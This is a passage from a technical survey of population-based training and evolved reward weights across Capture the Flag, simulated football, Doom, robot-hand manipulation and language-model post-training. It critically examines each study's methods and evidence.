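Its network has two recurrent parts, each of which carries information from one step to the next. The fast part updates at every step. The slow part updates once every several steps, at an interval that PBT also adjusts, and predicts what the fast part will compute until the next update. Training penalises the fast part for straying from that prediction, so it has to learn when new observations justify doing so. The researchers call this a temporal hierarchy, and they built it to encourage the use of memory and longer, more coherent sequences of actions. The two parts also share an external memory, where the network can store information and look it up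 later. Once an agent had found the entrances to both bases on an indoor map, it mainly recalled memories from those places.

The larger network has more settings for PBT to adjust. These include the update interval, two weights on the penalties that keep the network's internal predictions consistent, and a scale for the learning signal that passes from the fast part to the slow part. The difference between the full agent's 37 flags and the 9 for self-play with Quake points therefore combines the effects of the population, the evolved rewards, the network and these extra settings.

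### Matches against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games played with and against the agents in five tournaments of eight people. Each person played two practice games against scripted bots, then seven games in random teams with other people, full agents, and agents without the temporal hierarchy. The players did not know which kind of agent they were playing with and could not talk to each other.

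On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two full agents. A person beat two full agents only when teamed with an agent, and such a team had a 5 percent chance of winning. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

Some of this advantage came from aim and reaction speed. The agents succeeded in 80 percent of their tag attempts, compared with 48 percent for humans. On average, agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds and humans after 559. The agents won nearly all their games against mid-level scripted bots, and they still won 90 percent when the researchers discarded some of their successful tags to lower their accuracy to about 40 percent.

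For the 2019 post, Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21 percent of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12 percent. The delayed agents made about as many tags as the humans but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. Fast reactions therefore did not fully explain the agents' success.

The doubled reward for tagging could reflect the agents' accurate aim as much as the rules of Capture the Flag. The value of chasing an opponent depends on how often the chase ends in a tag, and these agents seldom missed at close range. A less accurate player might win more with a lower tag weight.

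Two professional games testers did better than the tournament players by looking for weaknesses in the agents. They played as a team against a fixed pair of full agents and were allowed to talk to each other. Even after twelve hours of practice, they won only 25 percent of their games on random maps and drew 6.3 percent.

The same two people learned to win consistently after six hours on a single complex map that the agents had not trained on. They played exploratory games to see which routes the agents preferred, drew maps of those routes, and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. IEEE Spectrum reported that this result was missing from the *Science* paper and appeared in a supplementary document for the press. The supplement to the 2018 preprint also describes it.

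Training in a population did little to prepare the agents for opponents who could spend six hours studying one map and planning with a partner. The agents' Elo ratings came from matches on constantly changing maps against others from the same population, none of which could prepare this way. An agent lost few rating points in training for taking predictable routes, so selection did little to remove the habit.

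## Simulated football players

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of agents to play two-against-two football in a physics simulator. This was a simpler case than Capture the Flag, published as a preprint in 2018, because the search evolved four reward weights instead of thirteen. In some versions, it also evolved how far into the future each reward counted.

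### The game and the population

Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can push itself forwards or backwards, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning so that an arm hits the ball. Players pass through one another, so there are no fouls. They choose a new action every 0.05 seconds. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds, so it lasts at most 900 steps.

The population has 32 agents, and the training code draws four of them at random for every match. As in Capture the Flag, the fitness is an Elo rating. When an agent is due for a comparison, the code picks another at random and calculates the first agent's expected win rate against it. If this is below 0.47, a deficit of about 21 rating points, the first agent receives a copy of the other's networks.

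The weaker agent copies the stronger agent's network but has only a 50 percent chance of copying each setting, whereas in Capture the Flag it copies them all. Each setting then has a 10 percent chance of changing by 20 percent. The weaker agent therefore keeps about half of its own reward weights, and the copied network may continue training with a combination of weights that neither agent had before. This makes selection of the weights less direct.

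The weights also have few chances to change. An agent must process 2 billion frames of play before its first comparison and another 400 million before each later one. A frame is one recorded step, and an agent can learn from the same frame more than once. A run of 50 billion frames allows about 120 comparisons per agent. Even if an agent lost every comparison, mutation would change a given weight only about 12 times on average.

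### Four rewards

The internal reward has four components:

- a reward when the agent's team scores;
- a penalty when it concedes;
- a reward for the player's speed towards the ball, which counts as zero when the player moves away;
- a reward for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal.

The last two are shaping rewards, and they differ in how easily an agent can exploit them. The ball's speed towards the goal adds up over time to the net distance it has moved towards the goal, so kicking it back and forth earns nothing overall, apart from the effects of discounting and throw-ins. This reward therefore behaves much like potential-based shaping. The reward for running at the ball has the same flaw as the one for the simulated bicycle, so a player can keep collecting it without touching the ball.

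None of the four directly rewards passing or leaving space for a teammate.

### A discount factor for each reward

In the fullest version, every component has its own discount factor as well as its own weight. The inner loop then maximises

J = E[ Σⱼ αⱼ (rⱼ,₀ + γⱼrⱼ,₁ + γⱼ²rⱼ,₂ + …) ].

Here j indexes the four components, rⱼ,ₜ is the reward from component j at step t, αⱼ is its reward weight and γⱼ is its discount factor. E is an average over matches. The outer loop can change all the αs and γs.

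An invented example shows why one shared γ is awkward. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and running at the ball is worth 0.01 per step. An agent can either score in 20 seconds (400 steps) or spend that time running at the ball.

| Discount factors | Value now of the goal | Value now of the running |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for both | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 for both | 0.67 | 3.30 |
| 0.999 for goals, 0.9 for running | 0.67 | 0.10 |

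With a short shared horizon, the reward for a goal is discounted to almost nothing. A long shared horizon preserves it but also adds up hundreds of small rewards for running. With the weights unchanged, the goal is worth more than the running only if the two rewards have separate discount factors. Cutting the running weight to a tenth would also make the goal worth more, but it would weaken the incentive to take the next step towards the ball, which a beginner needs. Liu and colleagues add that a short horizon makes the value of the shaping rewards easier to learn.

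An evolved weight is hard to interpret without its discount factor. A steady reward with weight α and discount factor γ contributes roughly α/(1 − γ) to the discounted return, so raising γ can increase the reward's influence tenfold even if α stays the same.

Separate discount factors also have a theoretical drawback. Suppose an agent will have to choose, 20 steps from now, between a goal worth 1 and a burst of running worth 2. Discounted at 0.999 and 0.9 per step, they are now worth 0.98 and 0.24, so the agent prefers the goal, but when the time comes to choose, it will prefer running. This reversal cannot happen with a single discount factor, which shrinks both values by the same proportion. Normally, if an agent switches to the actions with the highest correctly estimated values, its policy cannot get worse. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated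 Humanoid Football*, acknowledge that this guarantee does not hold when each reward has its own discount factor.

### How the rewards and the play changed

In the 2019 study, the relative weight on running at the ball fell quickly. The penalty for conceding drifted towards zero early in training, so scoring counted for more. It rose again near the end. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to score before they learned to defend. The late rise resembles the growing penalty for opponents' captures in Capture the Flag.

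In the version with separate discount factors, the horizon lengthened for goals scored, goals conceded and the ball's speed towards goal, but the horizon for running at the ball shortened once the agents had learned the basic movements. The internal reward thus moved closer to the match result, as one would hope from a search that selects for winning.

It is less clear how repeatable these trends are. Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment with three random seeds, reasoning that a setting that matters should evolve the same way each time. They found this consistency in the learning rate of the value network, which estimates future reward, and in the bonus that encourages varied actions. Neither setting is a reward weight, and the researchers do not claim the same consistency for the reward weights.

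Early in the same period, the agents' average speed towards the ball rose sharply and teammates crowded together. Later they ran at the ball less and spent more time at least five metres apart. The overall frequency of passes stayed flat, but passes of more than ten metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance.

The falling weight on running at the ball probably contributed to the decline in ball chasing. But agents that have learned to kick upfield gain less from chasing, and selection may favour a lower weight once the population chases less. As with home defence in Capture the Flag, the timing alone cannot show whether the changing weight caused the change in behaviour, and Liu and colleagues did not train a population with the same four rewards at fixed weights for comparison.

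### Testing for coordination

Liu and colleagues also tested what the agents' choices depended on. They took moments from play, replaced one part of the agent's observation with ten valid alternatives, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. They call this measure counterfactual policy divergence, and it is zero if the replaced information makes no difference. The method did not work for policies with memory, so they applied it to a simpler version of the agent.

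The ball's position had the largest effect, which peaked early. From about 5 billion steps, when the agents began to spread out, the positions of the other players mattered more and more. The teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's. Liu and colleagues count this as evidence of cooperation. It shows that the agents took their teammates into account, but an agent that merely kept out of its teammate's way would also show this pattern.

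A passing test is more direct. One player starts with the ball, both opponents stand in front of it in the centre, and a teammate waits on the left or the right. The table gives the total passes and interceptions across the first five seconds of 100 episodes, for the same agent at two stages of training.

| Training | Teammate's position | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion steps | left | 0 | 100 |
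| 5 billion steps | right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion steps | left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion steps | right | 56 | 27 |

The improvement is large on both sides, but much larger on the left. At 5 billion steps, the player with the ball always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate stood, so its 31 passes on the right were probably accidents. Some of the later agent's 56 may have been too. Even so, the later agent changed its play according to where its teammate was, and its reward had no component for doing so.

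Separate value estimates for each reward also show which rewards an agent has learned to predict at a given moment. In recorded matches, the two shaping rewards made up most of the estimated value at the start. Once one team had a clear advantage, the estimates for scoring and conceding made up most of it instead. Liu and colleagues conclude that PBT had found a balance in which good chances to score take priority. However, the size of an estimate is only a rough guide to how much that reward influences the agent's choice of action. If an agent would earn the same reward for running whichever action it chose next, that reward would not affect the choice, however large it was.

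### Teams that beat each other in a circle

There were no human players or scripted bots to measure the football agents against. Liu and colleagues instead took ten teams from earlier training runs and had them play a million matches. Three of the teams, A, B and C, formed a circle:

- A won or drew 59.7 percent of its matches against B.
- B won or drew 71.1 percent of its matches against C.
- C won or drew 65.3 percent of its matches against A.

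These percentages count a draw as a success for both sides, so they do not by themselves prove that the teams beat each other in a circle. But Liu and colleagues also compared goal differences and describe the results as non-transitive, meaning that team A can beat team B, and team B can beat team C, yet team A can lose to team C.

An Elo rating cannot represent such a circle, because it gives each team a single number. In this tournament, B ranked first with 1,084 points, C second with 1,069 and A fifth with 1,016. B won only 40.3 percent of its matches against A, although the usual formula gives it about a 60 percent chance of winning (Liu and colleagues give 62 percent).

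Elo ratings also depend on which other players take part. If a rock-paper-scissors tournament includes a second copy of scissors, rock wins two of its three pairings and paper wins only one, so rock looks like the best choice even though the game is as balanced as before.

Nash averaging, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, deals with both problems. It uses an imagined game in which two managers each choose a team, at random if they like, with any probabilities they want. In equilibrium, each manager's probabilities leave the other with no choice that wins on average. A team's score is its expected result against this equilibrium mixture. In rock, paper, scissors, the mixture gives each option a probability of one third. Adding a second scissors splits that option's third between the two copies and doesn't change any score.

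For three teams in a circle, the mixture is easy to calculate. Each team's probability is proportional to the winning margin in the match between the other two. If the football matches had no draws, A would beat B by 19.4 percentage points, B would beat C by 42.2 and C would beat A by 30.6. The mixture would then contain A 46 percent of the time, B 33 percent and C 21 percent. The team that Elo ranked fifth would get the largest share, because it beats the team that is strongest against the rest. (The actual shares depend on the draws.)

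Liu and colleagues evaluated their newly trained agents against three fixed opponents, A, B and C, weighted in this way. Training still used Elo as the fitness, so the distortions they corrected in the evaluation could have affected selection during the run.

### Did separate discount factors help?

Against the fixed opponents, the agent with separate discount factors learned faster. It reached an average lead of 0.2 goals per match after 15 billion steps, whereas a similar agent with a single discount factor needed 35 billion. But the agent with a single discount factor finished with the better score.

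Liu and colleagues also held a tournament of 50,000 matches among the best teams from five of their populations, and the agent with separate discount factors had the highest Elo rating. They suggest that the training population was less diverse than the fixed opponents, so an agent could do well against teams like its own but less well against unfamiliar ones.

The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because the agent with a single discount factor that had done better against the fixed opponents is not among the five listed entrants. Two entrants with memoryless policies are closely comparable, and the one with separate discount factors ranked higher. The evidence suggests that separate discount factors speed up learning, but it does not show that they produce a stronger final team.

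### The same game with a hand-set reward

Agents can also learn this game without evolved rewards. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2021) used a fixed, hand-designed reward. It gives a large reward for a goal and a tenth as much for reaching the ball for the first time. Before then, the player earns reward by getting closer to the ball. Afterwards, it also earns reward by moving the ball towards the opponents' goal and away from its own. Running back and forth earns nothing, as with potential-based shaping.

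The agents trained in three stages, first alone, then against one opponent and finally two against two. In the second and third stages, they faced fixed opponents from the previous stage. They learned to dribble, intercept and pass in under 40 million interactions. Samtani and colleagues say this is 1,000 times less data than the evolved agents needed, but they compare their agents' interactions with the frames the evolved agents processed. Many of those frames were repeats, so the true ratio for a single agent must be smaller. Samtani and colleagues also acknowledge that their players coordinate less clearly than the evolved ones, and they report no matches between the two.

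In their runs, speed towards the ball rose, fell sharply and then climbed steadily, and the team that passed better also moved towards the ball faster. Teams that spread out more did not pass more. The decline in ball chasing that accompanied cooperation in the evolved population is therefore not a general sign of cooperation.

### Humanoid players

The 2021 study, which later appeared in *Science Robotics*, replaced the sphere with a simulated human body that has 56 controllable joint movements. An untrained agent cannot make this body stand up, so Liu and colleagues divided the training into three stages. In the first, a network learned human-like movement from an hour and 45 minutes of motion-capture recordings of footballers. In the second, populations of agents practised four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a target. The researchers then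 trained four "drill priors", policies that each imitate the best agent from one drill without seeing the drill's target. In the third stage, a population of 16 agents played two-against-two football.

The real objective in this last stage is again the match result. Because this is too sparse to train on, the inner loop maximises a substitute, which the researchers call a surrogate objective:

J_train = J − λL.

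J is the same kind of weighted sum as in the 2019 study, with a weight and a discount factor for each of four rewards. L measures how far the agent's policy departs from a mixture of the four drill priors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing. The outer loop adjusts thirteen numbers (the four weights, the four discount factors, λ and the four mixture proportions), along with settings such as learning rates.

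Unlike a fixed shaping reward, the drill priors let an agent switch between drills. Its penalty is small as long as its behaviour is close to any one of them, so it can run as in the following drill and then kick as in the shooting drill. With the four priors in equal proportions, the penalty at any moment exceeds the agent's distance from the nearest prior by at most log 4 (about 1.4). In recorded play, the agents stayed closest to the following prior overall and moved towards the three ball-handling priors when they kicked.

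The training code measures fitness by Nash averaging. Each team consists of two copies of the same agent, and the code keeps a table of results for every pair of agents, in which old matches gradually count for less. From this table it calculates the equilibrium mixture of agents and each agent's expected win rate against that mixture, which is the agent's fitness score. Every agent in the mixture scores exactly 0.5, and no agent can score higher, so the strongest agents are tied. The search overwrites the agent with the lowest score, using a parent that it draws at random without favouring the best agents.

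In the humanoid study, the designers also restricted the reward for running at the ball to the nearest player on each team. In the earlier study, both teammates earned this reward at once, and the search could reduce the crowding only by changing the reward's weight or horizon. The designers' change removed part of the incentive to crowd, so any later division of labour is not due to evolved weights alone.

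The humanoids still chased the ball for roughly the first day of training. After about five hours, moving the ball changed an agent's policy 40 times as much as moving its teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By 80 billion steps, these ratios had fallen to less than 5 and less than 10, respectively. When a team had at least one player within two metres of the ball, both players were that close less than 15 percent of the time. In a passing test, the player with the ball kicked it towards the teammate's side in 60 percent of trials, slightly more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

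### What evolution contributed to the humanoids

Liu and colleagues compared four ways of training the football players, training three populations each way. The standard method did best. Agents with the drill priors but no shaping rewards learned to score, but they moved slowly and could not get up after a fall. Without the drill priors, agents in two of the three populations crossed the pitch by rolling on the floor. Those in the third learned to run but controlled the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands.

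Populations in which every agent rolled did not evolve to run, because fitness compares agents only with others in the same population. The best roller still gets a top score, and there is no runner for the others to copy.

The preprint does not measure what evolving the reward weights added, because all four methods used evolution and there is no chart of how the weights changed. In the split value estimates for one passage of play that Liu and colleagues analyse, the reward for running at the ball makes up the largest part of the estimated value overall. The ball's speed towards goal becomes significant at the first kick, and scoring becomes significant at the shot. Running at the ball was evidently still a large part of the internal reward in a well-trained agent, although the evidence comes from only one passage.

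The fourth method added two rewards for teamwork, one for kicking the ball towards a teammate and one for spreading out to control more of the pitch. These agents played well but were rated below the standard agents overall, and the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30 percent more slowly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rewards conflicted and that PBT had difficulty tuning the extra settings, perhaps because 16 agents were too few. In principle, the search could have recovered roughly the standard reward by lowering both new weights until they hardly mattered. The agents' lower ratings suggest that this search could not correct for even two unhelpful rewards.

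## Shooter games, robot hands and language models

In Capture the Flag and simulated football, an agent's fitness depended on its results against other members of its population. Researchers have since used PBT with other measures of success, such as kills in the shooter game Doom, objects moved by a robot hand and questions answered correctly by a language model. The Doom and robot-hand searches changed reward weights, while the language-model searches did not change the reward, although one changed the mixture of training tasks, which has a similar effect.

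### Doom

In *Sample Factory*, Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained populations of eight agents to play Doom on a single machine with four graphics processors. The agents earned reward for kills, for damaging opponents and for picking up new kinds of weapon. They lost reward for dying, losing armour and switching weapons too often. PBT adjusted the weights on these events along with the learning rate and two other training settings.

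Petrenko and colleagues used total kills as the fitness measure for matches against the game's scripted bots, because the agents soon won every match and PBT could no longer rank them by win rate. When the agents played duels against each other, fitness was 1 for outscoring the opponent and 0 otherwise.

Both measures affect which rewards survive. Total kills does not include deaths, so a penalty for dying improves an agent's fitness only if staying alive leads to more kills. In the duels, a tie counts for no more than a loss, whereas Capture the Flag counted a tie as half a win. An agent that wins 40 of 100 duels and loses the rest therefore ranks above one that wins 35 and ties the rest. This favours rewards that encourage risky play.

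Every 5 million frames, the training code mutated the bottom 70 percent of the population. Each setting had a 15 percent chance of going up or down by a factor of 1.2. A step up and a step down cancel exactly, so the weights do not drift downwards as they can in Capture the Flag. Each agent trained for 2.5 billion frames, enough for 500 rounds of mutation and about 50 changes to each weight, compared with at most 22 in Capture the Flag and about 12 in football. Fifty random steps could easily carry a weight to three or four times its starting value, even if the weight had no effect on play.

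The paper describes the copying rule in two different ways. In the appendix, the worst 30 percent of agents receive networks from the best 30 percent, but in duels only if the win rates differ by at least 35 percentage points. In the main text, an agent copies the best agent when its own win rate is less than half as high. If the best agent wins 60 percent of its duels and another wins 28 percent, the weaker agent copies under the main text's rule but not under the appendix's.

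The accounts also differ on what an agent copies. The main text mentions both the network and the settings, but the appendix mentions only the network. If the code copied only networks, a failing agent would receive a better network but keep its own reward weights. Good reward weights could not spread, and the weights would change only by random mutation.

The trained agents beat the bots in every match at the highest difficulty. They averaged 34.7 kills to 3.6 in duels and 80.5 to 12.6 in deathmatches, which have more players. Petrenko and colleagues then had the best agent trained by self-play duel the best agent trained against bots 100 times. The self-play agent won 78, lost 3 and tied 19.

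Petrenko and colleagues present this as evidence that population-based training produces more robust policies, but they used PBT for both agents. The agents differed in their opponents and fitness measure, so the result supports training against varied opponents but provides no evidence about evolved rewards. They did not train a population with fixed reward weights for comparison, and they do not list the starting or evolved weights.

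Petrenko and colleagues did not feed the previous reward into the Doom agents' network, because rewards can depend on information hidden from players, such as the damage dealt to an opponent. A mutated reward weight could therefore affect an agent only through learning, and the finished agent plays without its reward table. This makes the Doom agents easier to interpret than the Capture the Flag agents.

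### Robot hands

*DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) trained policies for a simulated robot arm with a four-fingered hand. Depending on the task, the robot has to pick up a block and hold it at a given point, throw it into a container, or, in the hardest task, move it through a series of target positions and orientations. Two of the tasks also have versions for a pair of arms, which must pass the block between them.

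The internal reward guides the agent through the stages of the task and includes a small penalty for fast joint movements. PBT could mutate five of the reward's coefficients. The table gives their starting values and their values in the best agent from one two-armed experiment.

| What earns the reward | Initial weight | Evolved weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand closer to the block | 50 | 74.8 | 1.50 |
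| Raising the block, until it is 15 cm above the table | 20 | 22.1 | 1.11 |
| Reaching 15 cm (paid once) | 300 | 414.4 | 1.38 |
| Moving the raised block closer to the target | 200 | 263.5 | 1.32 |
| Reaching the target | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | 1.32 |

An agent gets the two rewards for moving closer only for progress beyond the closest point so far in that attempt. It cannot get more reward by moving back and forth, as the simulated bicycle did, or by hovering near the target. This is true for any weights, so mutating them cannot reintroduce the loophole.

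The reward for raising the block has no such protection. The agent receives it at every step in proportion to the block's height, so it could hold the block at 14 cm and keep accumulating reward. If the formula measures height in metres, this earns 2.8 per step with the initial weights, or at most 280 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. The bonus for reaching 15 cm is 300, so even an agent that cannot yet reach the target gains slightly more by lifting the block the last centimetre. With the evolved weights and discount factor, the bonus is 414 and holding the block at 14 cm earns at most 276. This gives a weak agent a much clearer reason to finish the lift, although Petrenko and colleagues did not test whether it helped.

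All five weights rose, but their ratios changed little. Relative to the reward for success, the reward for reaching rose by 13 percent, the reward for raising the block fell by 16 percent, and the other two stayed within 5 percent. Each mutation multiplied or divided a weight by a random number between 1.1 and 1.5, so a single mutation per weight could have produced the whole table. The training also rescales returns, so the overall size of the rewards matters little. The table therefore gives little evidence that the search found a better balance than the designers had.

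The common rise in the other weights could still matter because the penalty for fast movement was not mutated. With those weights about a third larger, the unchanged penalty counts for about a quarter less relative to them. Fitness measures successes and not smoothness, so the outer loop does nothing to preserve the penalty's influence. Petrenko and colleagues warn that their policies push the robot to its limits and could damage real equipment. They do not connect this to the evolved weights, and agents with fixed weights may move just as aggressively.

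### Measuring success while the task gets harder

For the robot hands, the number of targets reached in a row, up to 50, is not a fair measure of fitness on its own, though it is the obvious one, because the task gets harder as each agent improves. At first, an agent must bring the block within 7.5 cm of the target. Each time it performs well enough, the training code cuts this tolerance by 10 percent, until it reaches 1 cm. Agents progress at different speeds, and ten successes in a row are much easier at 7 cm than at 2 cm.

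The fitness therefore combines the tolerance ε, in centimetres, with the number of consecutive successes N:

fitness = (7.5 − ε)/6.5 + 0.01N, while ε is above 1

fitness = 1 + N, once ε has reached 1

An agent with a tolerance of 4 cm and ten successes scores 0.64, less than the 0.71 for an agent with a tolerance of 3 cm and two successes. An agent that has reached a tolerance of 1 cm scores 3 with two successes. Selection thus favours agents that become precise quickly at first and reliable agents later.

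Petrenko and colleagues compared populations of eight agents with eight separate runs of ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same amount of computing. The best agent in the population did better than the best separate run on every task. On three tasks, PBT succeeded while the separate runs had almost no success. When a single arm had to match positions and orientations, none of the eight separate runs reached the 1 cm tolerance. With two arms, the best PBT agent averaged almost 40 successes out of 50.

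These gains come from the whole method, since no experiment held the five reward weights fixed while PBT adjusted everything else.

Larger populations did better still. With 32 agents and twice as much training for each, the best single-armed agent achieved more than 42 successes. Only this population found good solutions with a higher discount factor. For some orientations, its best agent put the block back on the table, turned it and picked it up again. This was slower than turning the block in the hand, but the agent was less likely to drop it and end the run. The higher discount factor had changed the agent's objective by giving later successes more weight, although the rewarded events were the same.

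### PBT for language models

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) adapts the robot-hand algorithm to language models. The models train with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and turns the result into a reward. A model's fitness is its score on a separate set of validation tasks.

Validation scores are noisy, so the rule for copying is stricter than in the games. Only a learner in the bottom quarter can change. If it is moderately behind the best learner, it keeps its network and mutates its settings. If it is far behind, it copies a stronger learner's network, keeps its own value or copies the stronger learner's for each setting with equal probability, and then mutates the settings. The code compares learners after equal running time, since some settings make each training step much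 slower.

Xu and colleagues compared PBT populations of eight learners with eight independent runs on four benchmarks. Enigmata consists of logic puzzles, and Nemotron mixes science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. Gaia2 and AppWorld test assistants that carry out tasks in simulated apps. Each learner trained for 66 hours, or 90 on Gaia2. PBT had the higher average test score on all four benchmarks. The table gives test scores in percent over the last fifth of training for every benchmark except Gaia2, whose results appear only as curves. "Selected" means the learner with the best validation score.

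| Benchmark | Independent, average | PBT, average | Independent, selected | PBT, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

The average scores overstate PBT's benefit if the aim is to produce one good model. PBT raises the average by replacing the worst learners, but a developer with eight independent runs can also discard the bad ones. The selected PBT learner beat the selected independent run by about five points on Nemotron and eight on the normal AppWorld test, with almost no difference on Enigmata. On the harder AppWorld test, the selected independent run scored four points higher.

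PBT helped most when the initial settings were poor. On Enigmata, Xu and colleagues deliberately started with settings that make training unstable. The independent runs averaged 40.9 percent, a population that only copied networks reached 70.1 percent, and the full method reached 76.4 percent. With well-tuned settings, copying alone did as well as the full method. On Nemotron, mutation without copying averaged 52.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent for both together.

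### A fixed reward and a changing mixture of tasks

Xu and colleagues did not mutate any reward weights. One setting they did mutate is called "RL objective", but it determines which of two algorithms turns rewards into updates. The rewards are fixed at 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise on every benchmark except AppWorld.

On AppWorld, a learner's reward is the fraction of checks it passes, while its fitness is the fraction of tasks on which it passes every check. If each task has four checks, a learner that passes three of them on every task has an average reward of 0.75 but a fitness of 0. A learner that passes every check on half the tasks and none on the rest scores 0.5 on both measures. Capture the Flag has a similar split between frequent rewards for training and a sparser measure for selection. The search can copy the second learner, but it cannot change how much reward learners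 get for passing only some of a task's checks.

On the other benchmarks, the same checking program supplies both the reward and the fitness, so selection cannot catch the program's mistakes. Xu and colleagues found many such mistakes in Enigmata and corrected the puzzles and checkers before their main experiments. In one kind of sliding puzzle, errors in the generator had made about half the boards unsolvable, and a model could earn about half the available score by always answering "no solution". If they had not fixed this, both loops would have rewarded that answer.

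For Enigmata, the search could also mutate 35 sampling weights, one for each family of puzzles. If family f has weight w_f, the training code draws a puzzle from it with probability

p_f = w_f / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₃₅).

Let A_f be the model's average reward on family f. Training then tries to raise

J = p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … + p₃₅A₃₅.

The probability of drawing a puzzle family multiplies that family's average reward, just as a reward weight would. If all the weights start at 1, each family supplies 2.9 percent of the puzzles. Raising one weight to 5 increases that family's share to 12.8 percent and lowers each of the others to 2.6 percent. On average, this updates the model in the same direction as drawing all families equally often and rewarding correct answers in that family five times as much, though the size of the update differs. The reward for each individual answer is still 0 or 1.

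Changing a reward weight in a game can change which action is best, since a football player must often choose between running at the ball and covering the goal. By contrast, a language model's input shows which puzzle it has, and sampling Sudoku more often in training does not change the correct answer to a crossword or a Sudoku. With unlimited capacity and training, the same policy could be best under every mixture that includes all the puzzle families. In practice, the mixture determines how limited training is divided among the families and which skills suffer when improving one makes another worse.

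The actual mixture also depends on what the model has learned. If all its attempts at a puzzle earn the same reward, they provide no useful comparison, so the code leaves them out of the update and draws a replacement. Families that the model always solves or always fails therefore have little influence, even with large sampling weights.

In the run with poor initial settings, the search spread the sampling weights widely. Across all families and learners, a tenth of the weights ended below 0.14 and a tenth above 5.28. Within one learner, a family with a weight of 5.28 would appear about 38 times as often as one with a weight of 0.14. But the validation set has only 229 puzzles, or six or seven per family, and each weight changed along with dozens of other settings. The weights are therefore only weak evidence of which families were worth more practice.

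### Teachers and students

*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) evolves the trained parameters of language models instead of their settings. Its main population has four teachers, which write programming problems, and four students, which solve them. All eight share one frozen model, and each has its own small set of added parameters, called an adapter. Every ten training steps, the code replaces the lowest-rated teacher and student with altered copies or combinations of stronger ones. The ratings come from TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo.

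The reward formulas never change. A student earns +1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. If at least one of the student's attempts solves a valid problem, the teacher earns the fraction of attempts that fail. If no attempt solves it, the teacher earns 0. With eight attempts, one correct answer gives the teacher 0.875 and eight correct answers give it 0.

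The formula for a teacher's reward is fixed, but the reward it gives depends on the teacher's current student. As the students improve, old problems stop earning reward and the teachers have to write harder ones. The problems became more complex over the run, while a single model that wrote and solved its own problems produced increasingly trivial ones. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the population's members averaged 38.2 percent and the single model averaged 34.1 percent.

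Evolution may have contributed little to this. One teacher and one student, with no population to select from, already beat the single model on most benchmarks, and Castanyer and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to separating the two roles. They also gave each adapter the same amount of computing, so the population of eight did about eight times as much training in total.

### Adapting several rewards without a population

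Other researchers change reward weights while a language model trains, but they use a rule or a gradient. *JudgePanel* (2026), a typical case, describes a judge model with four rewards, each with a target score. At every step, a rule compares each reward's recent average with its target and gives more weight to the rewards further behind. Once nearly all answers earn the same amount from one reward, that reward no longer helps the model tell good answers from bad, so the rule shifts weight to the other rewards. The adaptive weights did better than fixed ones in the paper's tests.

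*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of such a schedule. A model trained on seven chess subtasks, whose weights all started at about 0.14. It soon mastered recognising whether a move gives check, and the weight on that subtask fell to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 steps. The weight on predicting the best line of play rose to 0.24 by step 300, because the model remained worst at it.

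These rules adjust the weights based on how well the model does on each reward, whereas PBT uses a separate fitness measure. The difference matters when a reward is faulty. If a checker wrongly rejects most good answers, the model stays far below the target and the rule keeps that reward's weight high. PBT could lower the weight if learners that gave that reward less weight had better fitness, but this would take many learners and evaluations.

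Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, tried two methods on models rewarded for accuracy, brevity and clarity. In the first, people choose the weights, which stay fixed during training. The training code multiplies the total reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest model achieves a combination of validation scores that no earlier version matched or beat.

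With weights that favoured accuracy, this raised accuracy from 83.2 to 85.0 percent under one training algorithm and shortened the answers. With equal weights, accuracy fell slightly, to 82.5 percent. The second method does change the ratios. It uses gradients to estimate how much overall improvement comes from learning each objective, and shifts weight towards the more useful objectives.

Weights can also differ from one training example to the next. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) trains a shopping assistant this way. Rewards for reasoning tend to get more weight when a customer's request involves numbers, and rewards for natural language tend to get more weight in open-ended conversation.

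Giving a quality measure more weight in the reward does not always improve it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a fixed 3:1:1 weighting of three quality measures for models that generate process descriptions. The extra weight failed to improve the favoured measure in a Llama model and only partly steered a Qwen model, with side effects on the other measures. Such results are a reason to judge weights by what the trained model does, as PBT would.

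As of October 2026, no published work appears to have used PBT to evolve the reward weights used to train a large language model. The closest methods search over the code of the reward function. In *EvoNav* (2026), a language model rewrites reward code for robot navigation, including the weights of the reward components. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) scores reward programs in an outer loop by the validation results of the policies trained on them, but it uses those scores to train a network that proposes new programs instead of copying and mutating a population of learners.

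## Other methods that choose rewards automatically

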